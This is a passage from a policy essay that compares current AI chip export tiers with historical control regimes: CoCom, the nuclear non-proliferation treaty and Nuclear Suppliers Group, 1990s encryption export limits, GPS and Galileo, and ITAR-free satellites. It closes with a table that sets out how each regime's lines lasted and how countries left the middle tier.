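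The prediction of steady growth is weaker. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. But CoCom shortened its lists in 1954 and 1958, and its members agreed at a January 1988 meeting to keep cutting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. The AI rules have also both expanded and contracted, and a list of five countries has replaced the worldwide tiers of January 2025.

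CoCom's history supports a forecast that AI export rules will keep changing with politics. In the 1970s and 1980s, American presidents tightened controls in response to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Companies complained that this "light switch" diplomacy made it hard to sign contracts, and a cloud company in Singapore could make the same complaint now.

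### What remained after CoCom

It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. In 1978 the director of the US Defense Department's export control effort estimated that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Galeev and Sastry think CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they also call its results mixed. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on central planning, which left factories unable to make good use of the technology Soviet spies obtained.

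None of this measures the effect on neutral countries. Sweden and Switzerland remained rich industrial economies with strong engineering companies, so the controls left no obvious gap in their abilities. They lost sales to the East but kept access to Western technology, which mattered far more to them.

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, now has 42 members, including India, Russia and other former members of the Soviet bloc. It keeps a common control list but has no official target, and each government decides for itself what to export. Goswami notes in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that any member can block changes to the list, which has made it harder to add new technologies.

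CoCom's division of countries into members, neutrals and targets ended when it dissolved, but much of its system of lists and licenses survived. Less than two years later, in January 1996, the United States introduced its own country tiers for computer exports.

### The nuclear treaty's two lines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the most durable classification of countries in any of these regimes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The date had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no other country could qualify, regardless of its conduct.

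The treaty also let states without nuclear weapons buy civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most countries took this offer. Japan and Germany built large nuclear power industries despite their lower status under the treaty.

India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a Canadian-supplied research reactor with American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. From 1992, the group's members generally supplied only countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India would not do so because some of its facilities were military, so it had trouble buying foreign reactors and fuel for many years.

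In September 2008, 34 years after India's first nuclear test, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India following a long American diplomatic campaign. India had promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its voluntary halt to testing. India still has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state.

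India thus got much better access without a change in its legal category. In July 2026, by contrast, BIS moved the UAE into a group of close partners but kept the license requirement for most Emirati companies. In both cases, the exceptions affected access more than the formal category did.

The Indian exemption is a poor model for most countries. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia and saw a large market there. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, asked for similar treatment and did not get it.

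The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped to limit the number of nuclear states, but how much it helped is uncertain. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a forecast by US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. Four of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built some, although Israel has never confirmed it and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. The other four (Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany) never did, but the treaty was not the only reason, since all of them except Sweden also had American military protection.

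### Whether chips are like uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Several propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

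Belfield (2024) works out one such proposal, a "Secure Chips Agreement", in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A new international agency would set safety standards for the most advanced AI, and members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met those standards. To prevent diversion, each chip would have a unique identity recorded in a registry, and auditors would check a random sample. Later chips might have built-in features to verify their location.

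Belfield argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies. A country also cannot stockpile chips for long, because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive.

The proposal's best feature for the middle group is that a country could qualify through its own conduct. If the agency found that Malaysia fell short, Malaysia could correct the problem and ask for another review. No American chip rule since 2022 has offered such a clear route. Belfield admits that critics might still call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, and that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their access. The United States and its allies would probably write the standards, so most buyers would have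 to follow rules they had little part in making.

Lauren Kahn of the research center CSET and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They make three arguments:

- AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
- AI has no ingredient that governments can control as well as uranium and plutonium. Smugglers move chips, competitors may learn to make them, and better methods reduce the number that a developer needs.
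- A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, but the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nuclear programs have a fairly clear boundary between civilian and military activity. A power station can run without producing bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. AI data centers have no such boundary, because the same chips can serve a hospital and an army on the same day.

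The evidence so far supports Belfield's view that governments can control AI chips in the short run, since Huawei has not replaced Nvidia abroad. Kahn and Horowitz's opposing view may be right in the long run, since Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up.

Their point about gradual value matters most for country tiers. A bomb of the 1945 type would still make a country a nuclear power, so the NPT's 1967 cutoff is still meaningful. An AI chip from 2022 is already far behind the leading products. Any useful limit on chips therefore has to change every few years, and each change reopens the question of who may buy what. AI tiers are unlikely to become as permanent as the NPT's categories, though countries may face more uncertainty.

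Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it shows what will not work. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One work in the review concludes that rivals will not accept an AI scheme that locks in one country's advantage. Poland and Switzerland, both friendly to the United States, objected to the AI Diffusion Rule partly on those grounds.

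### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could easily export ordinary software only if it used short keys. Web browsers came in two versions, one with 128-bit keys for users in the United States and Canada and one with 40-bit keys for most other users.

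Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys:

40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

128 bits: 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 keys

In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a browser message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days by trying keys on some 120 workstations. Nobody could have tried every possible 128-bit key in the lifetime of the universe.

US export controls on encryption in the 1990s are the clearest historical case of different countries getting different versions of the same product, which some analysts now expect for AI models. Nearly every country was in the lower tier. A bank in Frankfurt initially got the same browser with weak encryption as a buyer in Jakarta, though the US government later allowed stronger encryption for banks.

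Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of the encryption export controls to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry. Foreign companies also took advantage of the controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999. In January 2000 the United States let companies sell strong encryption to most of the world after a one-time review. The middle group of countries disappeared almost at once, without each country having to negotiate its way out.

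In 2015, 15 years after the United States had dropped most of the controls, many websites and browsers still contained code for the weak export-grade keys, and security researchers found that attackers could make them use it. The flaw exposed American users as well as foreign ones. It was a lasting technical consequence of a tier system, though programmers fixed it quickly once they knew about it.

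Woodward and Rogoyski compare encryption with open-weight AI models, which people can also copy at almost no cost. The comparison holds for models already published, because no government can recall every copy. It is weaker for using them, because any desktop computer of the 1990s could run strong encryption, while the largest open-weight models need dozens of AI chips. A good encryption method can also stay secure for decades, but a model falls behind within months.

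Goswami calls the encryption rules a "Hollow Threat" because the United States controlled neither the supply of encryption nor other countries' policies. That description would fit a ban on downloading published models much better than it fits the chip rules.

### GPS and Galileo

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a closer match for AI models that customers use online, because the American government runs the satellites and can change the service at any time. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 meters. The American military and some allied forces had receivers for the better signal. Everyone else got the degraded signal, whatever country they lived in.

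Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. They expect similar duplication in AI because even friendly countries will never fully trust American assurances.

The timing of Galileo supports the comparison with GPS. The United States stopped adding deliberate errors to civilian GPS signals in 2000, but EU governments still committed public money to Galileo in 2002. They already had good access, so they were paying partly for protection against losing it. But they also wanted a civilian system under European control and work for European space companies. GLONASS is weaker evidence because the Soviet Union began it as a military system during the Cold War and would have wanted its own in any case.

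Galileo began offering services in December 2016, more than 14 years after the 2002 decision. It has been a success. Most new phones can use signals from several systems at once, so users no longer depend on GPS alone, and the United States has less to gain from threatening to switch GPS off.

This success would be harder to repeat in AI. Navigation satellites can work for more than a decade, and a signal accurate to a few meters will still be useful in ten years. AI chips and models need replacing much more often. The EU spent roughly €10 billion on Galileo up to 2020, far less than a one-gigawatt AI data center would cost.

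Galileo gave Europe a satellite navigation signal that the United States could not switch off, but most sovereign AI projects still depend on American chips. A fallback built on an open-weight model would at least be quicker to set up than a satellite system.

### Satellites without American parts

Commercial communications satellites are the best example of foreign companies designing American parts out of a product. In the late 1990s, American investigators found that US satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets after failed launches. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites to the list of controlled weapons in March 1999. The rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), required American approval to export a foreign satellite containing even one listed American part.

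The rules burdened allies as well as countries in the middle. A European manufacturer needed American permission to send its own satellite to a launch site, and the United States would not approve a launch from China. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began selling satellites that it described as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several of them from 2005 onward, including Palapa-D for an Indonesian operator in 2009. The new product gave that operator a choice of rocket that an American supplier could not have offered, although Indonesia was not the target of the rules.

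American manufacturers had roughly 60% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the late 1990s and about 40% by the middle of the following decade, according to industry figures. Critics of the rules often cite this decline. It is weak evidence of how much the rules themselves cost:

- The market for communications satellites collapsed around 2001, after the technology boom, so the shares before and after come from very different markets.
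- European companies had been merging and improving, and would probably have gained customers anyway.
- The totals include government satellites, which foreign manufacturers could rarely bid for.
- A few large orders can change the shares considerably from one year to the next.

There were too few ITAR-free satellites to explain most of the decline. Some customers may have bought ordinary European satellites to avoid American paperwork, but market totals do not show why customers chose a satellite. A better test would compare the American share of sales among buyers who wanted a Chinese launch and among those who did not.

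The independence was also incomplete. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space acknowledged that some of its "ITAR-free" satellites had contained controlled American parts, and blamed its suppliers for misclassifying them. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the less strict Commerce Department rules in November 2014, but kept its ban on sending them to China.

Europe started from a much stronger position than a country that now hopes for AI chips without American parts. Its companies could already build a whole satellite and mainly had to replace certain components. Because of the foreign direct product rule, an AI chip maker would also have to replace American design software and factory equipment. Huawei and its Chinese suppliers have gone furthest in trying to do this, with far more money and government support than any company in the middle group could expect.

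### Which comparison fits which part of AI

No single precedent fits AI as a whole. Encryption is the best comparison for published models, and GPS is the best for models that run on a provider's servers. CoCom is the most useful for chips, because it shows what happens to a country that controlled goods can pass through to reach the target.

Goswami sorts controls by how much of the supply chain the controlling country dominates and how well other suppliers cooperate. Nuclear controls score high on both. The American chip rules have strong control of supply but no body like CoCom to coordinate them, which puts them in the category that Goswami calls a "Fragile Bloc". For a buyer in the middle group, the important practical question is whether anyone else could supply the product, and how soon:

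| Regime | Kind of line | How long it lasted | How countries left the middle | Whether rival supply arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Political bloc and a list of goods | About 44 years, to 1994 | Yugoslavia by breaking with Moscow; Sweden and Switzerland secured their access through private agreements | Limited, because neutral suppliers cooperated |
| Nuclear treaty and supplier controls | A test before 1967; acceptance of inspections | In force since 1970 | India through a special exemption in 2008, with no change in its treaty status | Some, as India built its own reactors |
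| Encryption | Key length | Until 2000 for most products | Nearly all at once, when the United States relaxed the rules | Yes, within a few years |
| GPS | Accuracy of the signal, by type of user | Deliberate errors ended in 2000; the ability to deny service remains | All civilian users at once | Yes, but Galileo took more than 14 years |
| Commercial satellites | Any listed American part | About 15 years, to 2014 | Most at once, when the United States moved satellites to less strict rules | Yes, from existing European manufacturers |
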